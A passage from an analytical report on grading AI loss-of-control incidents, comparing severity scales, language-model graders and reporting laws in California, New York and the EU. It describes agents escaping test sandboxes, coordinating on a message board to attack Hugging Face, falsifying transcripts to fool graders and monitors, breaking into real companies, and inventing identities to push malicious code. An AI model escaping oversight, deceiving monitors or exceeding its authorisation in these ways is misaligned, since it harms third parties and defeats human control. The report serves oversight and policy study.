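The grading model also rated the harm in each post from 0 (no adverse consequences) to 6 (global and irrecoverable). As with Gruetzemacher's classes, the grades in between depend largely on the response the harm requires. Harm that can be repaired by routine work is a 2, and harm that takes specialised expertise or significant resources to repair is a 3. A 4 covers consequences that are severe or disruptive, or that need outside intervention. A 5 means severe and persistent harm to large populations.

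The instructions for this scale defined seven grades but allowed the model only five answers, from "none" to "very high", so it could not record "very low" or "catastrophic" harm. Nothing in the dataset came near a catastrophe, so this did not matter in practice, but a monitoring project would need to fix it before relying on the scale in an emergency.

Most of the harm was small or easy to repair, because the agents worked mainly with code and data that people could restore from backups. But one coding agent destroyed the live systems of a service that held two and a half years of students' submissions. Another misread an instruction to clear a cache and erased a user's entire drive, including years of photographs. A third agent, in charge of a cryptocurrency fund, gave about $270,000 to a stranger who had asked for a tiny fraction of that. That loss scores about 37 on Apollo's formula,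 far below the threshold of 62.

The severity of an agent's conduct did not always match the harm it caused. Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out that the more severe harms were the hardest to attribute to scheming, since an agent could have caused them by misunderstanding its instructions. By contrast, an agent from the Chinese company Moonshot pretended to be a different model for seven hours and invented stories to support this, but did no obvious damage beyond wasting time.

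Newspapers have blurred this distinction. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports that a growing share of incidents fall into a higher severity category, but adds that this is because of the degree of deception or misalignment involved. Most still caused no significant harm. In one case, an Australian's personal agent removed another gym member from the waiting list for a popular class so that its user could have the place. The agent apologised but could not restore the other person's position, so the loss was irreversible, though very minor.

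### Incidents that nobody reports

Neither METR nor the Loss of Control Observatory can randomly sample what AI agents do, so both depend on what other people notice and are willing to share.

Of METR's 44 incidents, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. Three come from an OpenAI blog post, and companies shared two more anonymously. The remaining 18 come from METR's own tests, where it found more than 100 cheating solutions and kept the ones that seemed most interesting on a quick review. Anthropic's large share probably reflects how much it publishes more than how its models behave. Because METR picked cases for their interest, the figure of 25 out of 44 doesn't estimate how often misbehaving agents deceive people.

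This selection most weakens the reassuring result that no agent effectively disabled monitoring, because an agent that had successfully erased its traces would probably not be in the catalogue. METR acknowledges that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not catch or report. To reduce the problem, it added its own tests to the public material and accepted anonymous reports. It left out evaluations designed to provoke misbehaviour, which would have biased the catalogue in the other direction.

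The number of undisclosed cases may be very large. Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026) cites a September 2026 Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected model behaviour. Many may prove trivial, but a catalogue of 44 cases cannot show what the typical or the worst episode looks like.

The Observatory records a case only if somebody notices the behaviour, recognises that it is odd and posts about it on X. Software developers posted most of the cases recorded in 2026, according to Eastern Eye. A hospital or a bank with the same problem would usually have to keep it confidential. Users also have to see through a deception before they can report it, so the Observatory, like METR, is likely to miss the most skilful deceptions.

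Some posts may also be fake, since screenshots, unlike shared chat links, can be doctored. Shaffer Shane and colleagues told the grading model to penalise promotional posts, jokes and implausible evidence. They compare the resulting data to Britain's scheme for patients to report side effects of medicines, in which individual reports may be wrong but a cluster is worth investigating. They expect their data to undercount real incidents, and propose searching Reddit and GitHub as well.

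Of the twelve kinds of evidence that Bollinger and colleagues rate, user-posted transcripts are one of only two to get the top rating for both feasibility of collection and value. Shaffer Shane advised on that research, so the endorsement is not fully independent. Despite this rating, Bollinger and colleagues conclude that public sources alone cannot detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence, because many of the most informative records are held inside AI companies.

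### A language model as the grader

Both schemes use a language model for part of the grading. In METR's, Claude Opus 4.7 places each incident within its tier. The overreach score is higher if a person would have struggled to do what the agent did, and the deception score is higher if people would have struggled to uncover the deception reliably. Incidents will therefore tend to move up within their tiers as models become more capable, even if the models are no more willing to break rules.

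Seven of the incidents involved Opus 4.7 itself, so the model was grading its own behaviour. This did not necessarily bias the scores, and METR publishes its prompts and every incident's score so others can check. A second grader from another company would be a simple safeguard.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues tested their grader against people. Two experts scored 52 posts, and the team compared nine models with the experts' consensus. The measure of agreement, quadratic weighted kappa, is

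kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

where each disagreement is the squared difference between two scores, so that a gap of three points counts nine times as much as a gap of one. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The two experts reached 0.70 with each other. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.77 with their consensus, the best result of the nine, and it was also the most consistent when it scored the same posts again. Averaging its scores with those of a second model brought no improvement.

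This is a respectable result, but it doesn't show that the model grades better than an expert. The consensus was usually the average of two people's scores, which is easier to match than one person's scores because averaging cancels out some of each person's quirks.

The test also provides little evidence of how accurate the model is near the cut-off. The 52 posts included clear examples of scheming-related behaviour as well as posts with no sign of it, and a grader can do well on such a mixture without reliably telling a 4 from a 5. That distinction matters because 516 of the 698 incidents scored exactly 5. If the model had scored every post one point lower, only 182 would have remained.

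False positives are another concern when genuine cases are so rare. If the model wrongly gave a 5 to just one in every 400 of the 183,420 posts, that would produce about 459 false reports, about half of the 895. A test on 52 posts is too small to detect an error rate that low. The team told the model to choose the lower score when in doubt and to assume an ordinary error unless the evidence suggested otherwise. That should help, but checking a few hundred of the posts that scored 4 or 5 by hand would be more convincing.

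*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) presents another grading scheme, which rates an agent by the worst action it took after an attacker planted instructions for it. The ratings range from refusing the instructions to sending private content to an outsider and then deleting the record. Fixed rules can compute the rating from the log of the agent's actions. A panel of leading models agreed closely with the rules on ranking the cases, but the models shared a blind spot for chains of actions that become more serious step by step. This is worrying for grading loss of control, since a strategic agent may never take a single step that looks alarming. It also suggests that adding more models to a panel won't help if they all miss the same thing.

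### More misbehaviour or more agents

The Observatory's best-known finding is that the number of incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. Shaffer Shane and colleagues checked whether people were just talking about the subject more. The number of posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold, and the number of posts that mentioned AI with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold. The share of filtered posts that scored 5 or more roughly tripled, from 0.2% to 0.6%.

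These comparisons rule out some explanations for the increase. For instance, if the grader had wrongly flagged a constant share of posts, the number of false positives would have risen 1.7-fold, as the number of posts did. Random variation is also very unlikely to explain the increase.

But both baselines measure how much people post about AI, not how much work they give it. The open-source agent framework OpenClaw came out in November 2025, and several companies released stronger coding agents over the following months. As with the Institute for Security and Technology's levels, the count could have risen simply because people were running more agents. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that wider use or a change in reporting habits could explain the rise. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many times a model could have misbehaved but didn't, and only AI companies have such figures.

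Later counts have not risen steadily. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026) gives 306 incidents in July 2026, nearly double the 158 in June, and 1,664 for the year so far. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) presents the July figures as a sharp rise. But July's 306 is slightly below the 319 that the Observatory found in the 32 days to March 12. The record seems to be a 30-day average of 11.3 incidents a day up to August 7, reported in DoNews' *英国AI失控事件激增* (2026), an automatically generated news item.

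### Whether conduct predicts severe loss

Harmless misbehaviour is worth grading mainly because it might warn of something worse. Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare it to near misses in aviation, which airlines report so that investigators can find a fault before it causes a crash. But aviation investigators can check decades of crashes to see which kinds of near miss tend to precede them. No severe loss of control over AI has occurred to compare with these scores, so researchers can't tell from either dataset whether a high score predicts one.

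The argument for a connection is that harm depends on access as well as conduct. An agent that gets around a restriction in order to delete files does limited damage on a laptop, but the same disposition could be disastrous in a power grid. This is plausible, but it implies that a conduct score can be used to forecast harm only if it is combined with information about what the agent will be able to access.

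The motive behind the conduct could weaken the connection. An agent that cheats to finish a task may have no reason to resist when people stop the task. Public reports often leave out the facts needed to judge the motive. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) examined 22 incidents and found six in which the agent could not have completed its task within the permitted limits. In nine others, the reports left this unclear. Breaking a rule is bad in either case, but it is harder to explain, and probably harder to fix, when a permitted route would have worked.

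Researchers can already test more modest predictions. The Observatory records conduct and harm for each incident, so they could check whether models with many high conduct scores in one quarter cause more accidents that do harm in the next. They would have to allow for people being more likely to post about an agent's behaviour after it has done them some harm.

METR proposes studying individual cases in more depth. It wants companies to log incidents systematically and independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The Decoder reports that these researchers would rerun the models in similar situations, test whether the models would have gone further in different circumstances, and search the training data for what encouraged the behaviour. METR estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish the basic facts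 sooner.

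## Where the law draws the line: reportable incidents in California, New York and the EU

Unlike the scales described so far, reporting laws require someone to act when an incident reaches a higher grade. As scales they are very coarse, since an incident is either reportable or not, and the few further divisions mostly set the reporting deadline. Where the line falls matters because a government may never hear about an incident below it.

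### California's thresholds for harm

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. It defines frontier models as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Loss of control of a frontier model is one of the four kinds of critical safety incident, but only if it causes death or bodily injury.

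California requires developers to report a loss of control of a frontier model if it injures even one person. The hypothetical water-treatment failure that kills 20 people is only a deviation on Apollo Research's scale, but if the agent responsible ran on a frontier model, the model's developer would have to report it there as a loss of control. The statute does not define "loss of control", so the developer might argue that it had never lost control.

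When nobody is hurt, the threshold is far higher. Developers must report harm from a "catastrophic risk", which involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. That sum is close to Apollo's $1.4 billion threshold, but damage on that scale is not enough by itself. The model must also have given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as theft or murder. The hypothetical trading agent that loses $10 billion and then shuts down at the first command has probably done none of these things, so its developer would not have to report the loss.

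SB 53 also covers unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), as well as tampering with them or stealing them. These incidents, too, are reportable only if somebody was injured or killed.

### Deception that has done no harm

Only one reporting trigger doesn't require harm. Like METR's tiers, it is based on the model's conduct. A developer must report a frontier model that uses deceptive techniques against the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour and demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

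These conditions exclude most of the evidence researchers have collected about deceptive AI, since much of it comes from experiments intended to provoke deception. They also exclude lies to customers. The Replit agent's false claim that Jason Lemkin could not restore his database would not count, because Lemkin was a user, not the developer of the underlying model.

In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) consider the increase in catastrophic risk the hardest condition to satisfy. They point out that a company often has to investigate further before it can tell whether an agent was deceptive or what its behaviour implies about future risk. Incident reports are supposed to produce that information, but the legal duty to report depends on already having it. Gruetzemacher's classes are circular in a similar way.

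### New York's shorter deadline

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a critical safety incident in the same words as California law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

The two laws differ mainly in their deadlines. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, while New York gives them 72 hours. New York's deadline runs from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so a company cannot delay its report by keeping an internal investigation open. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) explains that Illinois will also require reports within 72 hours from the start of 2027, under essentially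 the same definition.

In California and New York, a developer has only 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, about a critical safety incident that puts somebody in immediate danger of death or serious injury. But a loss of control becomes a critical safety incident only once it has injured somebody. Read literally, the 24-hour rule would not apply to an escaped agent that was about to cause its first injury, unless the agent had also met the conditions for deception. This is an odd gap in an emergency rule, though a sensible developer would call the authorities anyway.

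California and New York require little detail in incident reports. The forms must cover the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. Developers may amend a report when they learn more, but they don't have to.

New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These fines apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, although smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report.

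The training threshold also leaves out capable models trained with less computing power. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites University of Toronto researchers who showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. If such a model fell below the threshold, California would not require its developer to report an incident, and would encourage a report only if the developer also made frontier models. The developer might not know about the incident, because it cannot see how people use a model they have downloaded. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting duties to cover the whole supply chain.

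### Serious incidents in the European Union

The EU's AI Act uses the term "serious incident". DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, sets out the four outcomes that qualify:

- a death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of EU obligations intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

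Loss of control is not on the list, so an incident counts because of its consequences. Many of the terms are vague or undefined, which businesses have criticised. For example, if "irreversible" has its ordinary meaning, an agent could black out a city for a week without causing a reportable disruption, as long as engineers eventually restored the power. The blackout would then be reportable only if it had other qualifying effects, such as deaths.

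Companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European AI Office "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The version of the Code of Practice hosted by the Future of Life Institute sets deadlines of two to 15 days from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report.

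A company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach but ten to report a death, so the length of the deadline does not show how severe an incident was. The shorter deadline for breaches makes sense if the purpose is to help others respond in time, since a cyberattack may still be spreading.

The Code requires much more information than California and New York do, including the chain of events, the resulting harm and, later, an analysis of the root cause. Companies must update the report at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, then submit a final version within 60 days. Regular updates suit loss of control better than a single report, because an event that looks minor in its first week may turn out to be serious.

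The deadline for cybersecurity breaches is the most relevant to an escaping agent, but its legal basis is weak. The Act's four outcomes do not include such breaches, and companies sign the Code voluntarily. Fischer and Presta note that the European Commission counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but only in non-binding guidance. They think the Act arguably did not cover the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers that incident reportable but warns that future ones may not be. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* likewise says the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to be reportable.

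Separate rules cover high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or medical devices. According to Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, these rules start on December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system. The European Commission's *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), a draft guide to reporting under these rules, explicitly excludes incidents involving general-purpose models. *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (Hennis, 2026) explains that organisations using a high-risk system will also have to tell its provider about serious incidents, which should help with cases the provider cannot see.

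| Rule | Trigger | Harm required | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York | Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | California: 15 days. New York: 72 hours | California: Office of Emergency Services. New York: an office in the Department of Financial Services |
| California and New York | A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | None, but it must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk | As above | As above |
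| California and New York | Unauthorised access to model weights, or changing or taking them | Death or bodily injury | As above | As above |
| California and New York | A catastrophic risk comes true | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of property damage | As above | As above |
| California and New York | Any of these, with an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | As for the original trigger | 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police |
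| EU Code of Practice | Disruption of critical infrastructure | Serious and irreversible disruption | 2 days | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| EU Code of Practice | Cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights out of secure storage | A serious breach | 5 days | As above |
| EU Code of Practice | Death | One death | 10 days | As above |
| EU Code of Practice | Other harm to people, property or the environment | Serious harm, or an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | As above |
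| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Serious incident | Any of the Act's four outcomes | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure disruption or a widespread infringement | National market surveillance authority |

### An agent that gets out and hurts nobody

Suppose a large AI company tests an unreleased frontier model in a sealed environment and asks it to repair some software. The agent finds a misconfigured connection, reaches the internet and downloads a tool for the job. After 40 minutes, an engineer notices the traffic and shuts the agent down. The agent has not broken into anyone else's system, and the company has lost only a morning's work.

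The company does not have to report this to California or New York as a critical safety incident, because nobody was injured and the agent did nothing to hide its behaviour. None of the EU's four outcomes occurred either. The agent got past a security restriction, but that would be hard to call a serious cybersecurity breach.

California and New York might still learn of the escape from the summaries that large developers must send each state, by default every three months. These summaries cover any assessments the developers have made of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The escape could appear in one only if the company had included it in such an assessment.

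Suppose the agent disguised its traffic as routine software updates so that the company's monitoring would ignore it. That is a deceptive technique against the developer, and the test was not designed to elicit it. Whether the company must report it to California and New York depends on whether the episode demonstrates a material increase in catastrophic risk. The company could argue that downloading a tool is too minor to show a greater risk of killing 50 people. A regulator could reply that a model that evades monitoring for a trivial purpose could do so for a dangerous one. The EU's position would probably not change, since the agent did no more damage than before.

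In a worse version, the agent copies its own weights to a rented server abroad, where the copy runs indefinitely, pays its own bills and harms nobody. The engineers never find it. The EU's Code lists this kind of escape as a cybersecurity breach, so the developer would have five days to report it. But in California and New York, both the weights trigger and the loss-of-control trigger require an injury. Unless the model had deceived its developer in the way the law describes, the developer would have no duty to report even a permanent escape to either state as a critical safety incident.

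The company might also contest the European duty. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, an article on the AI Office's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic, that lawyers already dispute how far the AI Act reaches.

These gaps show up in real cases. Fischer and Presta wrote on November 30, 2026, that no AI breakout had clearly met the definition in California and New York law.

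### A definition that covers ordinary disobedience

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill with a far lower threshold, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Its definition of a loss-of-control scenario includes an AI system that behaves contrary to its instructions or operates beyond the scope its operators intended. Both the agent that downloaded a tool and OpenAI's Operator, which bought eggs without asking, would meet this definition.

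If a reporting law used this definition, companies would have to report almost every disobedient agent. But the bill would use it mainly to decide what a federal programme should test advanced models for, where a broad definition does less harm. Congress has not passed the bill, and Fischer and Presta note that no federal law clearly requires companies to report breakouts.

### Testing the triggers on ten incidents

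In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) investigated whether reporting criteria catch the incidents they should. They drew up eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response and applied them to ten cases. Five cases called for escalation, two for an alert and three for no international response.

One criterion requires immediate escalation, before anyone has confirmed any harm, if a model helps with a weapon of mass destruction, somebody steals its weights or its developer loses control of it. The untraceable copy would therefore qualify immediately. The criterion is modelled on the World Health Organization's rules, which require a country to report even a single case of smallpox.

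The criteria worked reliably for sudden, severe incidents in which AI had an identifiable role. Gomez and colleagues found definitions and severity scales least adequate for large-scale manipulation and psychological harm, rather than for loss of control. The harm in two such cases rated no higher than the third of five severity levels in any category, because the scale described emotional dependence and loss of dignity poorly.

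That result offers little reassurance about loss of control, because only one of the ten cases represented it. That case, in which an agent published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, received an alert rather than an escalation, although loss of developer control was on the list for immediate escalation. The authors evidently did not think that the developer had lost control, but they could identify neither the underlying model nor the agent's operator. Even a rule that a company must always report loss of control needs a definition of the term and enough information to apply it.

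Gomez and colleagues also applied their own criteria, and they acknowledge that other assessors might have reached different results. Their study is more useful for finding gaps in the criteria than for estimating how often reporting laws would miss an incident.

One gap in existing AI laws is that they assess incidents individually. SB 53's threshold for catastrophic risk refers to "a single incident", so it would miss 500 shopping agents that each made a small unauthorised purchase, even though the Institute for Security and Technology might treat the pattern as a serious warning. The EU's rules for computer failures at financial companies offer an alternative by requiring companies to combine incidents with the same root cause. They also set several moderate thresholds, such as a disruption that affects 100,000 clients or lasts more than 24 hours, while SB 53's threshold is very high.

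Passive loss of control is even harder to cover with incident reporting, because it may involve no incident. Gomez and colleagues propose that companies monitor gradual harms continuously and report abnormal changes. Banks already treat fraud in a similar way, expecting a certain level of losses and escalating when losses exceed it. Gomez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, which found severe potential for disempowering users in fewer than one in 1,000, though the rate was rising between late 2024 and late 2025. A regulator could set a limit on such a measure, but only after companies had agreed on a definition and collected enough data to know what was normal.

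### Whether companies should report near misses

The EU's Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Companies have to include a near miss in their reports only when it is part of a pattern connected to a serious incident. Gomez and colleagues found no binding AI rules that require companies to report near misses. International aviation rules, by contrast, require investigators to examine near misses without assigning blame.

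Arnold and Llerena argue that if laws require reports only of massive damage or loss of life, governments will mostly hear about incidents they already know of. They would make model theft and loss of control reportable even when nobody has been harmed. They would also consider requiring reports of unexpected behaviour, failures of safety or security measures, and signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking. Gomez and colleagues add that developers are usually the only ones who can see the early signs of an incident, and that they have the least incentive to report them.

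A broad reporting duty could easily overwhelm the people who read the reports. OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour in September 2026. If a state office received 10,000 reports a year, it would have to read about 40 every working day and could miss the few that mattered. Writing reports also takes time from engineers who may still be trying to contain an incident.

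Companies also have reason to worry about confidentiality, because a useful account of how an agent escaped describes a weakness that somebody else could exploit and may reveal trade secrets. California and New York therefore exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. The public will see only annual summaries with the companies' names removed. California's summaries are required from January 1, 2027, under the reporting section of SB 53 reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, and New York's begin a year later. But an annual summary would arrive too late to help another company with the same weakness, and Arnold and Llerena want governments to be able to warn vulnerable companies directly.

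Companies' fear of being punished for honest reporting is harder to address. A company that monitors its agents closely will find more near misses than a careless competitor, and if both report what they find, the careful company will look more dangerous. Arnold and Llerena note that companies that volunteer information already attract more scrutiny than those that stay silent. Matias and Zhang say New York's law gives some organisations an incentive to avoid reporting. Under the EU's Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but a regulator can still open an investigation because of it, and a competitor can still quote it.

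*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that existing proposals for incident reporting have different and sometimes conflicting policy goals. An emergency office needs a short warning immediately. Researchers looking for causes need details that may take weeks to assemble, and a regulator considering a fine needs evidence that a company is reluctant to provide. A single form with a single deadline is unlikely to meet all three needs.

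Arnold and Llerena propose reporting requirements that vary with the severity of the incident. Companies would still have to report the most severe incidents rapidly, but they could cover most others in periodic reports, which they could sometimes combine and anonymise. If an urgent report would interfere with containment, the company could send a simple notice first and the details later. The agent that downloaded a tool might be one line in a quarterly report, while the untraceable copy would have to be reported immediately.

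This answers most of the objection about overload, since officials can search a list for patterns without opening a separate file for every entry. It does less to protect honest companies. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a duty to report depends on a company's own risk assessment, the company has a reason to assess less rigorously or not at all, so the law must also set minimum requirements for the assessments. New York could start addressing this without a new law, because the RAISE Act allows its new office to consider additional reporting requirements. The state would still have to decide what belongs on the list, and Matias and Zhang note that no standards for AI incidents exist yet.

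## The agent break-ins of summer 2026, graded on each scale

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that AI agents had acted against real computer systems or people during tests of the agents' hacking ability. These incidents are a better test of the scales than invented scenarios because investigators have published what the agents did, how people stopped them and what damage they found.

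### A message board and 700 attackers

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a string of text called a flag. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. METR found that some tasks were unintentionally impossible.

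On July 8, stuck agents began leaving messages for each other in a shared internal service for installing software. METR estimates that about 1,200 agents had joined this message board by July 13 and sent over 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never took part. About 700 of those on the board joined an attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face reconstructed roughly 17,600 actions over four and a half days, according to the Institute for Security and Technology.

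Most of the agents had already found the right flag by cheating, and they expected an automated grader to read their transcripts and disqualify them. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked, while OpenAI puts more emphasis on agents looking for solutions online. The attack could not have raised their scores, because OpenAI's version of the grader never checked how an agent had found its flag.

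Some agents recognised that Hugging Face was outside their task. One wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and could be risky, but added "Yet goal solution." A second paused over the same problem, and another agent responded by posting "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

Hugging Face was the first to notice the break-in. Its security team and its own AI agents detected and stopped the activity on its servers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*. Their response may not be the only reason the activity stopped, since METR found that many of the attacking agents' runs ended early on July 12 for reasons it could not determine. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data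 was safe, according to OpenAI's technical report.

An alert on July 19 led OpenAI to agents that had gained administrator control of one of its research clusters. On July 20, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and realised the two cases were probably connected. OpenAI stopped the evaluation. By July 25 it had also stopped all training and use of the internal research model behind most of the attack, but on July 29 it found and shut down one more version from the same family.

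OpenAI had missed several earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a previous message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, an alert led responders to similar activity in an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents' heavy use crashed the shared service on July 4. OpenAI closed the route they had used and resumed testing on July 7, but agents were back on the internet the next day.

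The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials, copied a limited amount of private data and downloaded four private code repositories. They also misused an account and an application belonging to customers of two other companies. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data or its products.

These figures are less certain than they look, because METR's three investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Their investigation stopped at July 13, so it did not cover the later break-in at OpenAI itself.

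### Incidents that Anthropic had not noticed

Two days after OpenAI's public disclosure, Anthropic began searching its own tests for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found six, across three incidents, in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic's partner Irregular had built the tests. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open.

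In the most damaging incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It took credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. According to a later Anthropic assessment, the model also deleted records. In the second incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 real systems installed it in about an hour. The library's automatic defences removed the package, but the model used credentials from one of the 15 systems to enter a security company's database. In the third incident, an internal research model broke into one company's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

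Anthropic halted its cybersecurity tests on July 23, long after the earliest incidents had ended. The two victims it had reached by July 30 had not detected anything. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

### Fake identities in a British test

The British case involved no escape, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, and agents took 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The Institute for Security and Technology gave a total of 17, with 15 by Mythos 5, but AISI's own count is the better source. Bhushan (2026) also gives 19 in *AI agents don't have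 to break security controls to go rogue*.

In the most serious run, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It invented several people to pressure the maintainer to accept the change. When someone publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. It also left notes offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

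The maintainer refused the code. AISI's security monitoring detected unusual outgoing data on July 28, three days after the behaviour began, and staff ended every run within an hour of the alert. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. For example, a member of the public opened the agent's code, and used an isolated environment only because they suspected the code was malicious.

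### Grading the Hugging Face break-in

The Institute for Security and Technology has rated these incidents, and lawyers have published opinions on whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face case. The other grades in the table are this report's own, based on each scale's published criteria and the known facts, so the scales' designers might disagree with them.

| Scale | Grade for the Hugging Face break-in | Basis |
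|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Deviation, which is not a loss of control | Criteria applied to the facts |
| Gruetzemacher | Class 0, close to a "nuisance rogue" | Criteria applied to the facts |
| METR, overreach | High, but probably short of the top tier | Criteria applied to the facts |
| METR, deception | Subversion of routine monitoring, on a small scale | Criteria applied to the facts |
| Loss of Control Observatory, harm | 3 or 4 out of 6 | Criteria applied to the facts |
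| Institute for Security and Technology | Level 2, together with the other two sets of incidents | The institute's own rating |
| California law | Probably not reportable | Fischer and Presta: no breakout has clearly met the definition |
| EU AI Act | Disputed | Herbosch: reportable. Fischer and Presta: arguably not |

Apollo's grade depends on cost. Replacing stolen credentials and rebuilding servers is expensive, but nothing in the accounts of the break-ins suggests a loss near the $1.4 billion needed to reach the line at 62. If OpenAI and Hugging Face had together lost $100 million, the event would score 54. OpenAI also delayed training runs for its most advanced models, which may have cost a great deal. But the estimates that Stix and colleagues made for their scenarios mostly cover the cost of the disaster itself, not the precautions people take afterwards.

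The event would be a deviation on Apollo's scale no matter how close it came to causing wider damage. One agent changed a private Hugging Face code repository and drafted a request to merge the change, but the change never reached the live service. Many organisations download models and data from Hugging Face, so tampering with its software could have spread the damage much further.

Gruetzemacher's framework puts the break-in near the bottom because OpenAI could easily regain control. The agents depended on OpenAI's computers, and the company could stop the evaluation without restricting anyone else's infrastructure. The agents had left a program for relaying commands on Hugging Face's servers, but no copy of the model. They sometimes called themselves a "swarm", but they had not spread widely enough to count as one in Gruetzemacher's sense. Hugging Face was in a worse position than OpenAI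 because it could evict the agents but could not switch them off.

Recovery was easy only once OpenAI understood the threat. On July 5 it contained the agents without neutralising the threat, and they rebuilt their message board within days. On July 19, agents running on a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in storage, and used them to regain administrator access. This is the reset that Gruetzemacher warns about. To neutralise the threat, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, disabled 311 repositories that served as the message board and began rebuilding the compromised cluster. This response took a lot of work but is still Class 0.

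The break-ins rate much higher on METR's tiers. The agents defeated routine security at two companies, and at least some of them did so after recognising that the target was out of scope. The top of the overreach scale involves resisting an active investigation or a shutdown. Finding a new route to the internet after the July 5 clean-up doesn't demonstrate such resistance, because agents seeking internet access would have looked for another route whether or not anyone was trying to stop them.

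On deception, METR found that agents did extensive research into faking, editing and deleting their own transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained successful falsifications, all small, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. The falsifications were aimed at the grader, but they would also mislead a person or a safety monitor reading the transcript. This case came closer to erasing the evidence than any of the 44 in METR's earlier catalogue, and it weakens METR's reassurance about routine monitoring.

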